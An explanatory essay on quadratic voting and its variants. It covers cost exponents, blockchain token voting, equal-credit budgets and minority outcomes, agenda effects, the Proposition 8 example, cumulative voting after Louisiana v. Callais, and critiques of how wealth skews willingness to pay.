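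In an online appendix, Eguia and Xefteris calculated results for electorates of 200 to 4,000 voters. Each voter has a one in four chance of gaining from a policy and otherwise loses 1. If a quarter of voters gain, each must gain more than 9 for the policy to win at k = 3, more than 3 at k = 2, and more than about 1.73 at k = 1.5.

If the gain is 2, the policy should therefore fail at k = 3 and k = 2 and pass at k = 1.5. With 200 voters, the rule gives the intended result 98.6 percent of the time at k = 3, 85.8 percent at k = 2 and 68.7 percent at k = 1.5. With 4,000 voters, the figures are 99.99, 99.0 and 91.5 percent. The rule is least reliable at k = 1.5, partly because a gain of 2 is close to the threshold of 1.73. If the gain is 4 and there are 200 voters, the rule gives the intended result 89.7 percent of the time at k = 1.5 and 82.3 percent at k = 2.

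These are calculations about perfectly rational voters. Eguia and Xefteris ran no experiments, and suggested that others compare different cost curves in the laboratory.

### Aims that no exponent serves

Conversely, a price list that meets their conditions can produce only rules in the family, or rules that almost always agree with a member of it in large electorates. In a 2019 draft, Eguia and Xefteris list the principles that define the family. Among other things, a rule must not depend on people's names, and it must treat the two options alike, respond smoothly to small changes in intensity and give the same answer whatever unit intensity is measured in.

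Some reasonable aims conflict with these principles. A society might want to ignore everyone who would pay less than $10 and count everyone else equally, so that trivial preferences drop out and fanatics get no extra weight. No choice of k will produce that rule, because a voter's weight jumps at $10. Nor will any k give more weight to a group because it has lost the last ten votes, since everyone faces the same prices regardless of past results.

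Designers can easily make the rule favour the status quo by charging less for votes to keep it than for votes to change it. Take the 60 against 40 at k = 2, and suppose the 60 are defending the status quo at half price. Each of them buys two votes instead of one, so they win by 120 to 80. In general, at k = 2 and half price, the supporters of change need more than twice their opponents' total willingness to pay. The size of the discount is a second setting for designers to choose, and it raises the same difficulty as the first, since somebody has to decide how much protection the status quo deserves.

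### Choosing the exponent

The formula k = 1 + 1/ρ gives the exponent once a society has chosen a weight for intensity, but it does not help with that choice. Suppose a new road would save 10,000 residents $1 each and take a garden that one resident would pay $5,000 to keep. At k = 2 the road wins by 10,000 to 5,000. At k = 1.5 the resident keeps the garden by 25 million to 10,000. Someone who thinks no number of tiny gains justifies a serious loss to one person will prefer the second result. If they think instead that each resident should have an equal say, they will prefer an exponent high enough that the one resident has little effect on the result.

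Lalley and Weyl call quadratic voting an "optimal intermediate point" between dictatorship and majority rule. It is optimal for maximising the sum of values, an aim they adopted before they derived the price. In a footnote to their equilibrium paper, they write that many other objectives are possible, many of them concerned with distribution, and that they chose the utilitarian one because economists have studied it most.

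One reason to use the square, besides familiarity, is that at any other exponent the efficient option may lose even in a large electorate. This matters only to people who value efficiency even when the winners don't compensate the losers, as in Carol's case.

In the abstract of a 2018 draft, Eguia and Xefteris equated the limiting case in which the most intense voter decides with the maximin rule of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that societies should arrange their institutions to benefit the worst-off. The comparison makes sense if the person with the most at stake would also end up worst off. In the published article, they dropped the label and referred to the person with the greatest willingness to pay, who may well be the richest.

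Eguia and Xefteris point out that lobbying, campaigning and donating are also ways to buy influence at a rising cost. If a country's politics works like this, its decisions follow the rule whose exponent matches those costs, even if nobody chose it and whether or not the citizens would approve of it.

### Other curves for blockchains

Blockchain designers have begun to adjust the exponent to limit the influence of large holders. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger, and many blockchains give people influence in proportion to the coins they hold, so a few large holders can dominate. In *Polynomial Voting Rules*, Tang and Yao (2022) proposed separating voting power from a holder's share of the coins, drawing partly on quadratic voting. They proved that under their rules each voter's power shrinks towards zero over time, which keeps anyone from controlling the system.

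In *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) give each holder votes equal to their number of coins raised to a power γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Quadratic voting is the case γ = 1/2. For someone who spends everything on one proposal, γ = 1/k, where k is the cost exponent, so a smaller γ corresponds to a higher cost exponent. They prove that any γ below 1 spreads votes more evenly than one vote per coin, and they give a procedure for finding the γ that limits the largest holder's influence to a chosen level.

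Suppose one person holds 100 coins, twenty people hold one each, and each person's votes equal their coins raised to the power γ. The large holder has 83 percent of the votes at γ = 1 (one vote per coin), 33 percent at γ = 1/2 and 14 percent at γ = 1/4. The exponent γ applies to the coins people own, whereas the exponent in quadratic voting applies to what they choose to spend. At γ = 1/2, the large holder therefore casts ten votes and each small holder casts one, however much or little they care about the proposal.

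## Which minorities gain when everyone has equal credits

Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the advantage of large holders. But how a voter spends credits shows only how much an issue matters to them compared with the rest of the ballot. Whether a minority gains therefore depends on how its members' concerns are spread across the issues on the ballot, compared with everyone else's.

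### How a voter divides a budget

Suppose that a voter has B credits and that the ballot contains m issues. The strength of the voter's preference, u, and the chance that one more vote matters, p, can now differ from issue to issue. With v votes already on an issue, one more credit buys 1/(2v) of a vote, which is worth pu/(2v). If this figure were higher on one issue than on another, the voter would gain by moving a credit, so the best split makes it equal on all of them. Votes on each issue are then proportional to pu, and because their squares must add up to B, the number of votes on issue j is

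v_j = √B × p_j u_j / √((p₁u₁)² + (p₂u₂)² + … + (p_m u_m)²)

A voter has 100 credits and two issues on which the vote seems equally close. The voter values winning the first at 4 and the second at 3, and so casts eight votes on the first and six on the second, which cost 64 and 36 credits. If the vote on the second issue seems twice as close as the first, the voter casts about 5.5 votes on the first and 8.3 on the second.

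Doubling every u or halving every p leaves the votes unchanged. Discouragement therefore hurts a persistent minority less than in the money version, since a voter who thinks all the contests equally hopeless still spends the whole budget. A voter who loses hope about one issue moves credits to another.

### The share a minority needs

A voter who cares about one issue casts √B votes on it. A voter who cares equally about m issues, and thinks them equally close, casts √(B/m) on each. Now let a minority make up a share s of the electorate and care only about one issue. Everyone else opposes the minority on that issue, but cares equally about m issues including that one. The minority wins if

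s√B > (1 − s)√(B/m), which means s > 1 / (1 + √m)

| Issues the majority cares about (m) | Votes each majority member casts on each, with 100 credits | Share the single-issue minority must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 41% |
| 4 | 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 25 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 1 | 9% |

If a minority with a share s of the voters spends all its credits on one issue, it wins when majority members each spend less than a fraction (s/(1 − s))² of their credits against it. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the budget. It is about 18 percent for a minority of 30 percent, 6 percent for a minority of 20 percent and 1 percent for a minority of 10 percent. A minority of 4 percent wins only if its opponents spend less than a fifth of a credit out of every hundred. If 100 voters have 100 credits each and can buy only whole votes, that minority loses by 96 votes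 to 40 even when each opponent casts a single vote. Very small groups win only when almost everyone else ignores the issue or takes their side.

In the first row of the table, the minority's opponents are as focused as it is. If a linguistic minority cares above all about schools that teach in its language, and the majority cares above all about closing them, both sides put all their credits on the schools and the larger side wins, as it would under majority rule.

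A minority with many grievances also does badly. If its members care equally about a issues, they cast √(B/a) votes on each, and against a majority spread over m issues they need a share above 1/(1 + √(m/a)). When the majority is spread over ten issues, that threshold is 24 percent for a minority with one grievance, 39 percent with four and 50 percent with ten. Suppose that 20 percent of voters care five times as much as everyone else about each of ten issues. In the money version, if willingness to pay reflects this, they win all ten by 100 to 80. With credits they lose all ten by 80 to 20, because caring more about everything doesn't give them extra credits. A persistent minority that loses on most issues can therefore have the strongest complaint against majority rule and gain nothing from the credit version.

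Such a group can still win something by giving up on most of its grievances. A minority of 30 percent that spreads its credits over ten issues casts about 95 votes per hundred voters on each, against the majority's 221. If all its members put everything on one issue while the majority still spreads its credits evenly, they cast 300 votes and win it. If they choose two, they cast 212 on each and lose both. The majority can match 300 votes on an issue, but this takes about 18 credits per member, so it can defend only five of the ten. The minority therefore wins one issue if its members agree on which and the majority can't guess it, which requires coordination even if nobody pools or trades credits.

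### Who writes the ballot

The people who draw up a ballot can change the result on one issue by changing what else is on it, even if no voter's opinion changes, because voters divide their credits among the issues they care about. Suppose 100 voters have 100 credits each. Thirty-five care only about keeping a clinic open, so they cast 10 votes each for it. The other 65 want to close it. If they care equally about three issues including the clinic, they cast about 5.8 votes each against it and win by 375 to 350. If the ballot also includes a stadium proposal that matters to them just as much, they cast five votes each against the clinic, and it survives by 350 to 325.

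Adding an issue can also hurt the minority. If a fifth question threatens something the 35 value as much as the clinic, and the 65 care about it as much as they do about each of the other four, the minority casts about 247 votes on each of its two causes and loses both, because the majority casts 291 on each of its five. An official could defeat the clinic's supporters by putting a second threat to them on the same ballot.

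Splitting a question has a different effect because it divides the value at stake. Suppose the four-issue ballot has separate questions on the clinic's building, staff, pharmacy and opening hours, each worth a quarter of the whole. Each of the clinic's supporters casts five votes on each part, for a total of 175 per part. The 65 care much less about each part than about their other three issues, so they each cast about 1.4 votes on it, for a total of about 90. The minority's narrow lead on the clinic becomes a wide lead on every part.

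If the ballot splits the stadium in the same way instead, the majority spend fewer credits on the stadium. They can then cast about 5.5 votes each on the clinic, 361 in total, and close it. The clinic's supporters also lose if the clinic is split into four parts and losing one part means losing all four. They have to win every part with five votes each, while the opponents can put their 25 credits on one part and defeat it by 325 to 175.

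The same arithmetic applies when one question bundles two proposals. If a question combines closing the clinic with a tax cut that the 65 want just as much, they cast about 8.2 votes each and win by 531 to 350. If a question instead combines keeping the clinic with building a new road, and 30 of the 65 want the road as much as they want the clinic closed, those 30 have no reason to vote on it. If the other 35 of the 65 oppose both proposals, they cast 286 votes against 350, and the clinic stays.

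These effects are weaker on long ballots of minor items, because adding one more issue hardly changes anyone's budget. Lalley and Weyl's theorem for credits assumes such a ballot. A town with a handful of large decisions a year is far from meeting that assumption, and the choice of which issues to put on the same ballot can matter as much as the voters' opinions.

### One election with several options

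*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) models a single election in which voters divide credits among competing options and one option wins. Each voter can cast whole votes for or against any option, within a budget of B credits. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the rule is "majority safe" with or without a fixed budget, and argue that the budget makes it still more resistant to the tyranny of the majority because it removes the influence of wealth.

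They call a voting rule majority safe if an option that at least half the voters rank first is not guaranteed to win. This protects minorities only weakly. Suppose that 55 voters like X slightly more than Y and hate Z, while 45 voters want only Y. With 100 credits, each of the 55 might cast five votes for X, three for Y and eight against Z, and each of the 45 might cast eight for Y and four against each of the others. Y then beats X by 525 votes to 95. But if the 55 see that Z has no chance, they can each cast seven votes for X and seven against Y, and X wins with 205 votes to Y's −25.

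With only two options, quadratic voting stops protecting minorities with strong preferences if everyone votes to get the best result. Leftover credits are worth nothing, so a voter who barely prefers X spends as many as one who is desperate for Y, and the larger side wins. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that results for the money version carry over to large electorates with budgets, because each person's spending shrinks as the electorate grows and any budget is eventually enough. But spending shrinks in the money version because people would rather keep their money, and voters have no reason to keep credits.

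They also prove that adding a near-copy of a losing option, or an irrelevant option, doesn't change the result. Both proofs assume that voters keep their existing votes when the new option appears. A voter who has already spent the whole budget can't vote on the new option without changing those votes, so the agenda effects described above return. The rule also fails another of their tests, because a voter can sometimes get a better result by rating another option above their true favourite.

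### Equal budgets and equal feelings

The credit version gives everyone the same total intensity. This resembles relative utilitarianism, for which the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms in 1999. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's welfare so that their worst possible outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, and chooses the outcome with the largest sum. Someone who cares about only one issue gives it a weight of 1, and someone who cares equally about four gives each a weight of 1/4.

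With equal credits, a person with four issues casts half as many votes on each as a single-issue voter does, whereas relative utilitarianism would give them a quarter of the weight. Under relative utilitarianism, a single-issue minority facing a majority spread over m issues needs more than 1/(1 + m) of the voters to win, which is 20 percent for four issues and 9 percent for ten. With credits, the thresholds are 33 and 24 percent. If 25 percent of voters care about one issue and the rest about four, the minority wins under relative utilitarianism but loses with credits. Quadratic voting therefore favours people with many concerns more than exactly equalising total intensity would.

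Either way, the equality is an assumption, and economists have long disputed whether one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's at all. *A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding*, an essay by the blogger kronosapiens about a related rule for dividing a fund among projects, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that comparing utilities between people has "no meaning", because choices reveal only which of two things a person prefers. The essay also gives Amartya Sen's counterexample of the emperor Nero and the burning of Rome, where hardly anyone hesitates to say that the Romans' suffering outweighed Nero's pleasure.

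A ballot with credits provides more information than Arrow's argument allows for. If Carol casts eight votes on one issue and four on another, and thinks both are equally close, she has shown that the first matters twice as much to her. But the ballots don't show whether Carol's eight votes reflect a stronger feeling than Ann's eight. The Nero example shows that people can make some such comparisons confidently, including in cases that equal budgets get wrong. Suppose that a disabled resident depends on four ballot measures, for a ramp, a bus route, a pharmacy and home care, while a neighbour cares only about stopping the ramp, which would spoil a view. The neighbour casts ten votes against the ramp, and the resident casts five for it.

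kronosapiens objects in general that such rules maximise a stand-in for welfare, whose distance from the real thing nobody can measure, and that people have more reason to exploit the gap as more comes to depend on the result. Voting rules of every kind have this problem, as the essay acknowledges. A supporter of equal credits can give up the claim to measure feelings and defend the budget as a matter of fairness. On that view, everyone gets the same total say and decides where to use it, and nobody gets more by feeling or claiming to feel everything more strongly than other people do. This is a reasonable argument, but it gives up the claim that the result is best for welfare. It also leaves the disabled resident outvoted.

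### Same-sex marriage in California

In 2008, Californians approved Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage, by 52 percent to 48. Posner and Weyl think a minority lost to a majority that cared less, and they tested the result with a rough calculation for the version of quadratic voting that uses money.

Posner and Weyl assumed that lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people made up about 4 percent of the state's population and same-sex couples 0.7 percent of its households. They also assumed that each couple would pay $100,000 for the right to marry and each gay person $20,000 for the option, for a total of $57 billion. If the rest of the population split 52 to 44 and both sides cared equally, the ban on same-sex marriage had 3,040,000 more supporters than opponents among them. Each of these extra supporters would have had to be willing to pay $18,750 for the ban to be efficient. Posner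 and Weyl found that hard to believe in a state with a median household income of $61,021.

The calculation mistakenly multiplies the share of households by the number of people. The average household has nearly three people, so this makes the couples' part almost three times too large. Correcting it lowers the figure from $18,750 to about $13,000, which is still more than a fifth of the median household's income.

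In what they called a more realistic version, the extra 8 percent of supporters would pay $6,000 each on average, and the 4 percent of opponents would pay $20,000. If everyone thinks a vote has one chance in a thousand of mattering, each supporter buys three votes for $9 and each opponent buys ten for $100. For every hundred Californians, that makes 40 votes against the ban and 24 for it.

This result depends on everyone else's preferences cancelling out. If the 44 percent who opposed the ban and were not gay would also pay $6,000 each, the opponents' total is $344,000 per hundred people, against $312,000 for the supporters. But if the supporters would pay about $6,620 each, just over 10 percent more, the ban would pass. Many supporters had religious reasons for their vote, so a gap of that size is quite possible. The example makes a good case that the gay minority had more at stake per person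 than anyone else, but a much weaker case that the ban would have failed.

Gay voters also need allies in the credit version, where they would have had no chance without the 44 percent of voters who were heterosexual and opposed the ban. If each gay voter puts all 100 credits on the issue, together they cast 40 votes for every hundred Californians. If everyone else casts the same number of votes each, the ban fails only if that number is below five, which means each of them spends less than a quarter of their credits on it. If the ban's supporters instead cast five votes each and its heterosexual opponents cast four, the ban passes by 260 to 216.

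Posner and Weyl concede that quadratic voting would not have blocked the ban if the gay population had been "too small or too poor", or if the ban's supporters had cared enough. Equal credits remove the problem of poverty, but a minority can still lose because it is too small or its opponents care enough. Posner and Weyl also address the objection that a right shouldn't depend on how much anyone would pay for it. They reply that governments recognise rights only when those rights have enough political or institutional support, and that gay people would do better under quadratic voting than under majority rule. This is a fair comparison of the two voting rules, but it doesn't help a minority that would lose under both.

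They also accept that quadratic voting would have been useless against Jim Crow, the racial segregation laws of the American South, because southern states kept Black citizens from voting. Even giving Black citizens the vote and equal credits might not have been enough. Wherever white voters cared as much about keeping segregation as Black voters cared about ending it, relative to their other concerns, the larger group would have won.

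### Winning seats and winning decisions

Most American elections fill offices, so a racial minority's usual complaint is that it can't elect anyone. Posner and Stephanopoulos (2016), in *Quadratic Election Law*, say quadratic voting fits awkwardly with America's legal and political traditions. They discuss modified versions that could survive legal challenge, and argue that even these would fix many of the present system's faults. Georgescu and colleagues describe the modified rule as the credit version, used for several votes with two options each.

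Lawyers have an older remedy, cumulative voting, which gives each voter as many votes as there are seats and lets them stack those votes on one candidate. President Clinton nominated its best-known advocate, the law professor Lani Guinier, to run the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division in 1993, but withdrew the nomination after opponents attacked her writings on race and voting. Lewyn (1994), in *How Radical Is Lani Guinier?*, illustrates the problem by describing a city that is 59 percent white, has a six-member council and votes along racial lines. White voters win every seat if the whole city elects all six members, but Black voters probably win one or two if the city is divided into neighbourhood districts.

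Suppose the other 41 percent in this city vote together. Under cumulative voting, they have 246 votes for every hundred voters in the city, and can give 123 to each of two candidates. To keep either from winning, white voters would need to give more than 123 votes to each of five other candidates, or more than 615 in all, but they have only 354. Black voters are therefore sure of two seats.

Credits give no such assurance if the city fills each seat in a separate contest. If each white voter spreads 100 credits evenly over the six contests, white voters cast about 241 votes in each. Black voters who concentrate on two contests cast 290 in each and win both. But if white voters learn which two, they can move all their credits there, since they have no opposition in the other four, and win both by 417 to 290.

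In some places, minorities have won a larger share of seats under cumulative voting or proportional representation, a family of systems that give groups seats roughly in line with their votes, than under single-member districts. *Proportional Representation and the Voting Rights Act* (Stephanopoulos 2024) cites data on small southern localities in the 1990s. Where these used cumulative voting, or limited voting, which gives each voter fewer votes than there are seats, the share of seats won by Black candidates was close to the Black share of the population. It was lower under single-member districts and lower again where the whole locality elected every seat. Localities usually adopted cumulative or limited voting to settle lawsuits over race, so they may have had unusually well-organised Black voters, which could explain part of the difference. In New Zealand, the Māori share of seats in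 parliament had never passed 7 percent under single-member districts, but it jumped to 13 percent when the country adopted a proportional system.

But two members of a council of six can still lose every vote by four to two. Guinier made this point about Black legislators. She proposed that minorities should in some circumstances have a veto on matters critical to them, and that legislators should be able to use cumulative voting on bills. Lewyn reports that cumulative voting on bills was far more controversial than cumulative voting in elections, which the Reagan and Bush administrations had approved for local use. Guinier thought majority rule was fair when majorities shift, so that the losers on one issue can join the winners on the next. But she thought members of a group that always loses have little reason to take part.

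Cumulative voting on bills is close to the credit version, except that each vote costs one credit no matter how many a legislator casts. Suppose the council has four bills before it and each member gets four votes. If the two Black members put all their votes on one bill, they win it by eight to four against their four colleagues, who vote once on each bill. If each member instead has 100 credits and the price is the square of the number of votes cast on a bill, the two members can cast 10 votes each on that bill while their colleagues cast five each on every bill, and the result is a tie at 20 to 20.

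Giving one vote per credit helps the minority more than quadratic voting does, but it turns small differences in how strongly people feel into large differences in votes, as selling votes for money at a fixed price would. Someone who thinks one bill is slightly more important than another, and expects the two results to be equally close, will spend every credit on the first.

Proportional representation gives a group a lasting say in every decision, but not enough votes to win one alone. With credits, a group has a chance of winning a particular decision if it uses all its credits there, which leaves it no say in the others. A group with one overriding concern, such as farmers who need a water allocation, may do better with credits. A racial minority with an interest in nearly everything a council does has more to gain from seats, or from seats combined with some way for the council to weigh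 how strongly its members care about each issue.

### Vote dilution after *Callais*

Neither credits nor proportional representation requires officials to sort people by race, because voters decide for themselves whom to vote with. This has mattered more in the United States since April 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* narrowed the main federal protection against vote dilution. Dilution means arranging elections so that minority citizens can vote but have less chance than others of electing the people they want.

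Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids electoral maps that dilute the votes of racial minorities. In 1980 the Supreme Court required proof that officials meant to discriminate, but Congress amended the law in 1982 so that a discriminatory result was enough. From 1986, a group challenging an electoral map had to show that it was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that white voters usually voted together to defeat the candidates it preferred. Courts then weighed the other circumstances.

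In *Callais*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a state breaks section 2 only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets the state's political goals, and show that party loyalty can't explain the racial divide in voting. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that challengers lose if either race or party could account for a map. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan called a racial motive "nearly impossible" to prove.

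Within weeks of the ruling, some state legislatures had redrawn their maps to remove districts where a minority group was the majority. Bedillion (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* that the ruling also wiped out a court victory by Black plaintiffs in Mississippi, which was to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under new maps. Wang (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* that the remaining protections include state voting rights acts, some of which allow courts to order proportional systems. After the November midterms, an election-law expert quoted by Schoenherr (2026) in *WashU Expert* said that the results may have softened the decision's immediate political impact but not its long-term consequences.

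Under the ruling, a city or state that wants to give minorities more influence without drawing districts by race could adopt quadratic voting or a proportional system, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress remains free to pass race-neutral standards. But a minority that lost influence under quadratic voting, perhaps because officials had put several measures aimed at it on the same ballot, would find it hard to sue. The case concerned maps, but the Court based its test on the Fifteenth Amendment, which it reads as banning only intentional discrimination in voting, so the same test probably applies to voting rules. Plaintiffs would then need evidence that officials chose the ballot questions because of race, and officials could answer that those were the issues that needed deciding that year.

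## Wealth and the equal right to decide

In the money version of quadratic voting, a minority can lose because it is poor, as Posner and Weyl conceded about the Californian vote on same-sex marriage. What people will pay for an outcome depends both on how much it matters to them and on how much they would miss the money. The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher worked out when the second factor leads quadratic voting to the wrong option by the utilitarian standard, which adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person's equally. They also asked whether a rule that sells votes can be legitimate even when it leads to the right option.

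### Willingness to pay and welfare

Let w be the welfare that a voter has at stake in a decision, and let b be the voter's marginal utility of money, which is the welfare that one more dollar would bring. Utilitarians usually assume that b falls as people get richer, because a rich person who loses a dollar gives up a small luxury and a poor person gives up something they need. Voters will pay for an outcome up to the point where the money is worth as much to them as the outcome, so willingness to pay, u, equals w/b. Substituting this into v = pu/2, the formula for the number of votes a person buys, gives

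v = pw / (2b)

Suppose that a rich voter and a poor voter each have 300 units of welfare at stake, and that a dollar is worth one unit to the rich voter and three to the poor one. The rich voter would pay up to $300 to win, and the poor voter up to $100. If both think one more vote raises their chance of winning by two percentage points, the rich voter buys three votes and the poor voter buys one.

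The efficient option therefore depends on who has the money. Suppose that 50 people with 300 units each at stake want A, and 50 people with 450 units each at stake want B. If A's supporters are rich and B's are poor, A wins by $15,000 to $7,500. If the two groups swapped wealth, B would win by $22,500 to $5,000, although nobody's preferences had changed. Laurence and Sher conclude that willingness to pay does not measure the merit of a policy, especially on a cultural question such as marriage.

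No price list that is the same for everyone always selects the option with the larger total welfare. Only the squared price always does so when a dollar is worth the same to everybody, so a rule that worked in every case would have to be quadratic. But the squared price can fail when the value of a dollar differs between voters. Suppose one voter has two units of welfare at stake and values a dollar at one unit, while an opponent has three units at stake and values a dollar at three. The outcome is worth $2 to the first voter and $1 to the second, so the first buys more votes and wins. A higher cost exponent would not solve the problem, because it reduces the weight of intensity along with the weight of wealth.

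### When views divide by wealth

The extra weight of the rich does no harm if rich and poor hold the same range of views with the same range of intensities. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are rich and a dollar is worth three times as much to the poor. In each class, 60 percent prefer A and have one unit of welfare at stake, while 40 percent prefer B and have two. B leads by 64 units to 48 among the poor and by 16 to 12 among the rich. The rich buy three times as many votes for each unit, but this only adds to B's lead. Majority rule would choose A by 60 to 40. Laurence and Sher prove that when views and intensities are distributed alike in both classes, quadratic voting is the best possible rule by the utilitarian standard.

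At the other extreme, all the rich want one thing and all the poor want another. There are still 20 rich and 80 poor voters, and each rich voter has one unit at stake. The table shows what happens as each poor voter's stake rises.

| Stake of each poor voter | Total welfare at stake (poor, rich) | Total willingness to pay (poor, rich) | Better option for total welfare | Majority rule chooses | Quadratic voting chooses |
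|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8, 20 | 2.7, 20 | The rich's | The poor's | The rich's |
| 0.5 | 40, 20 | 13.3, 20 | The poor's | The poor's | The rich's |
| 1 | 80, 20 | 26.7, 20 | The poor's | The poor's | The poor's |

Majority rule picks the wrong outcome when a poor voter's stake is less than 0.25 of a rich voter's, because the poor then win a contest that matters more in total to the rich. Quadratic voting picks the wrong outcome when that ratio is between 0.25 and 0.75, a range that Laurence and Sher call the "corrupting influence of money". Above 0.75 the two rules pick the same outcome.

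The upper limit of that range rises with inequality. If a dollar were worth ten times as much to the poor, quadratic voting would err until each poor voter had 2.5 times as much at stake as each rich one. If each person in the richest 1 percent had a hundred times as much wealth as each person in the other 99 percent, and the value of a dollar fell in proportion to wealth, the 1 percent would outvote everyone else by 100 to 99 when all had the same amount at stake.

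Whether quadratic voting or majority rule does better overall therefore depends on how often ballot questions divide people by wealth. Posner and Weyl argue that the rich are often on both sides, as they are on climate change, but they also cite evidence in a footnote that the wealthiest Americans tend to be on the same side of an issue. They add that governments already use willingness to pay in cost-benefit analysis, in which agencies weigh a regulation's gains and losses in dollars. But regulators ignore differences in wealth where counting them would be most offensive. Posner and Weyl note in another footnote that regulators use one value for everybody's life, although in principle the method would put a higher value on the lives of the rich.

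The squared price does limit a single rich person. To outvote a thousand poor people who each spend $1, one person would have to spend more than $1 million. Posner and Weyl calculate that if Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire former Italian prime minister, had spent €2.5 billion, about half his fortune, he would have bought 50,000 votes, less than 0.2 percent of the total in an Italian general election. This largely answers the fear that one billionaire will buy an election, but it does little to stop a rich class from outvoting a poor one. If a thousand poor people buy one vote each, a thousand rich people can defeat them by buying two votes each, for a total of $4,000.

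### Charging the rich more

One remedy is to make votes cheaper for the poor. Suppose v votes cost (k/b)v² dollars, where k is any fixed number and b is the value of a dollar to the voter. Then b cancels out, and everybody buys votes in proportion to the welfare they have at stake. Laurence and Sher prove that this is the only price that always gives the utilitarian result. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, the price becomes a percentage of what a person owns. One vote might cost 0.01 percent, which is $1 for someone with $10,000 and $100 for someone with $1 million. Two votes would cost four times as much.

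Laurence and Sher still hesitate to recommend the weighted price. The ordinary squared price works without any information about the voters, but the weighted one requires a figure for how much more a dollar matters to one person than to another. Economists might try to infer that figure from the gambles people accept, but Laurence and Sher argue that it is largely an ethical judgment, and that a country should not build a speculative ethical judgment into voting rules that have to last. They also expect many citizens to take offence at any wealth test for voting, whether it favours the rich or the poor.

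The first worry may be less serious than it looks. Suppose officials charge for votes in proportion to income, the rich earn ten times as much as the poor, and a dollar is worth only three times as much to the poor. This price overcorrects. In the two-class case, the poor win when each has more than 0.075 of a rich voter's stake, though they should win only above 0.25. These mistakes favour the poor, but they cover a much narrower range than the mistakes under the uncorrected price, and a narrower range than those under majority rule. Posner and Weyl suggested basing the price on taxable income as a fallback in their original article. In 2017 they replied to Laurence and Sher that this would be hardly more difficult than any other tax based on income, and easier than persuading the public to accept quadratic voting at all.

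### Questions about who gets the money

Posner and Weyl count it in favour of quadratic voting that the rich could not use it to rob the poor. They imagine a scheme that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1 percent. Nobody in the top 1 percent would spend more than $49 to pass it, which buys seven votes. The poorer half could stop it by buying half a vote each for 25 cents.

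But if everyone buys votes in proportion to what they have at stake, the vote on the scheme ends in a tie. For every person who gains $50, fifty people lose $1, so the total willingness to pay is the same on both sides. Laurence and Sher point out that this is true of every pure transfer, because a dollar is worth a dollar to whoever might gain or lose it. A proposal to take $50 from each of the richest 1 percent and give it to the poorer half would tie too, and any administrative cost would defeat it. A proposal to compensate the people who lost the previous vote would also end in a tie.

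Another example in Posner and Weyl's article shows how far this indifference goes. One person with a lifetime income of $100 million would gain $99 million from a bill, and 99 people with lifetime incomes of $1 million would lose $1 million each. The article uses the case to show, correctly, that the poor could afford to defend themselves. The rich person would spend about $5 million on 2,200 votes, while each opponent would spend only about $500 on 22 votes, giving the opponents 2,178 votes in total. But quadratic voting favours neither the status quo nor a bill that takes away the entire lifetime incomes of 99 people and roughly doubles one person's.

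When a proposal both transfers wealth and increases the total, the votes reflect only the increase. Suppose a reform brings $500 to each of the 20 rich voters and costs each of the 80 poor voters $100. It passes because the total gain of $10,000 exceeds the total loss of $8,000. If a dollar is worth three times as much to the poor, the reform lowers their welfare by 24,000 units and raises that of the rich by only 10,000.

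Posner and Weyl reply that redistribution is mostly a form of insurance, because people do not know whether they will fall ill or lose their jobs and would pay for taxes and benefits that protected them. If everyone voted behind a veil of ignorance, knowing nothing about their own prospects, they would all support the plan that best balanced protection with the incentive to work. If everyone already knew their fate, nobody would want insurance, and Posner and Weyl accept that quadratic voting would then favour abolishing redistribution. They think real voters are somewhere between these two cases, and that the result would be close to the one chosen behind the veil.

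Laurence and Sher answer that when everyone faces the same risks, everyone agrees, so any voting rule would do. When people face different risks, quadratic voting protects them only against the ones they can still pay to avoid. For a person born into poverty, the risk of being born poor has already come true. Helping that person doesn't insure anyone else of voting age against that risk, so voters would be deciding on a transfer, not on insurance. Generous rich voters might still support the help, as Posner and Weyl say, but the amount would then depend on how much they wished to give.

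Posner and Weyl are more convincing about the weakness of majority rule here. Any 51 percent of the population can vote to tax the other 49 percent, and nothing ensures that the 51 percent will include the poor. They describe Latin American countries where power alternates between governments that tax everybody to pay for middle-class pensions and governments, backed by both the rich and the poor, that dismantle the state. This is a reason to distrust majority rule on redistribution, but it doesn't give quadratic voting a way to decide the question.

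Weyl also replies that if the tax system already strikes the best possible balance between equality and incentives, an extra dollar does the same total good in anybody's hands. The dollar is worth less to a rich person directly, but the prospect of having it encourages people to earn more, and the tax on their earnings helps the poor. Adding up dollars would then amount to adding up welfare, and the range in which quadratic voting errs in the two-class case would disappear. Weyl believes that rich countries are close enough to such a system for the argument to hold roughly. Laurence and Sher doubt this and ask how close a country would have to be. They add that the argument works at best for small policies, while voters have to decide large ones, and that a voting system must also work when the distribution of wealth is bad.

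### Refunds

The money version returns the proceeds to the voters. Most of the money comes from the rich, who buy most of the votes. Posner and Weyl see this as a benefit to the poor, because a poor person who does not care about an issue can in effect sell unused influence and spend the cash on something more useful.

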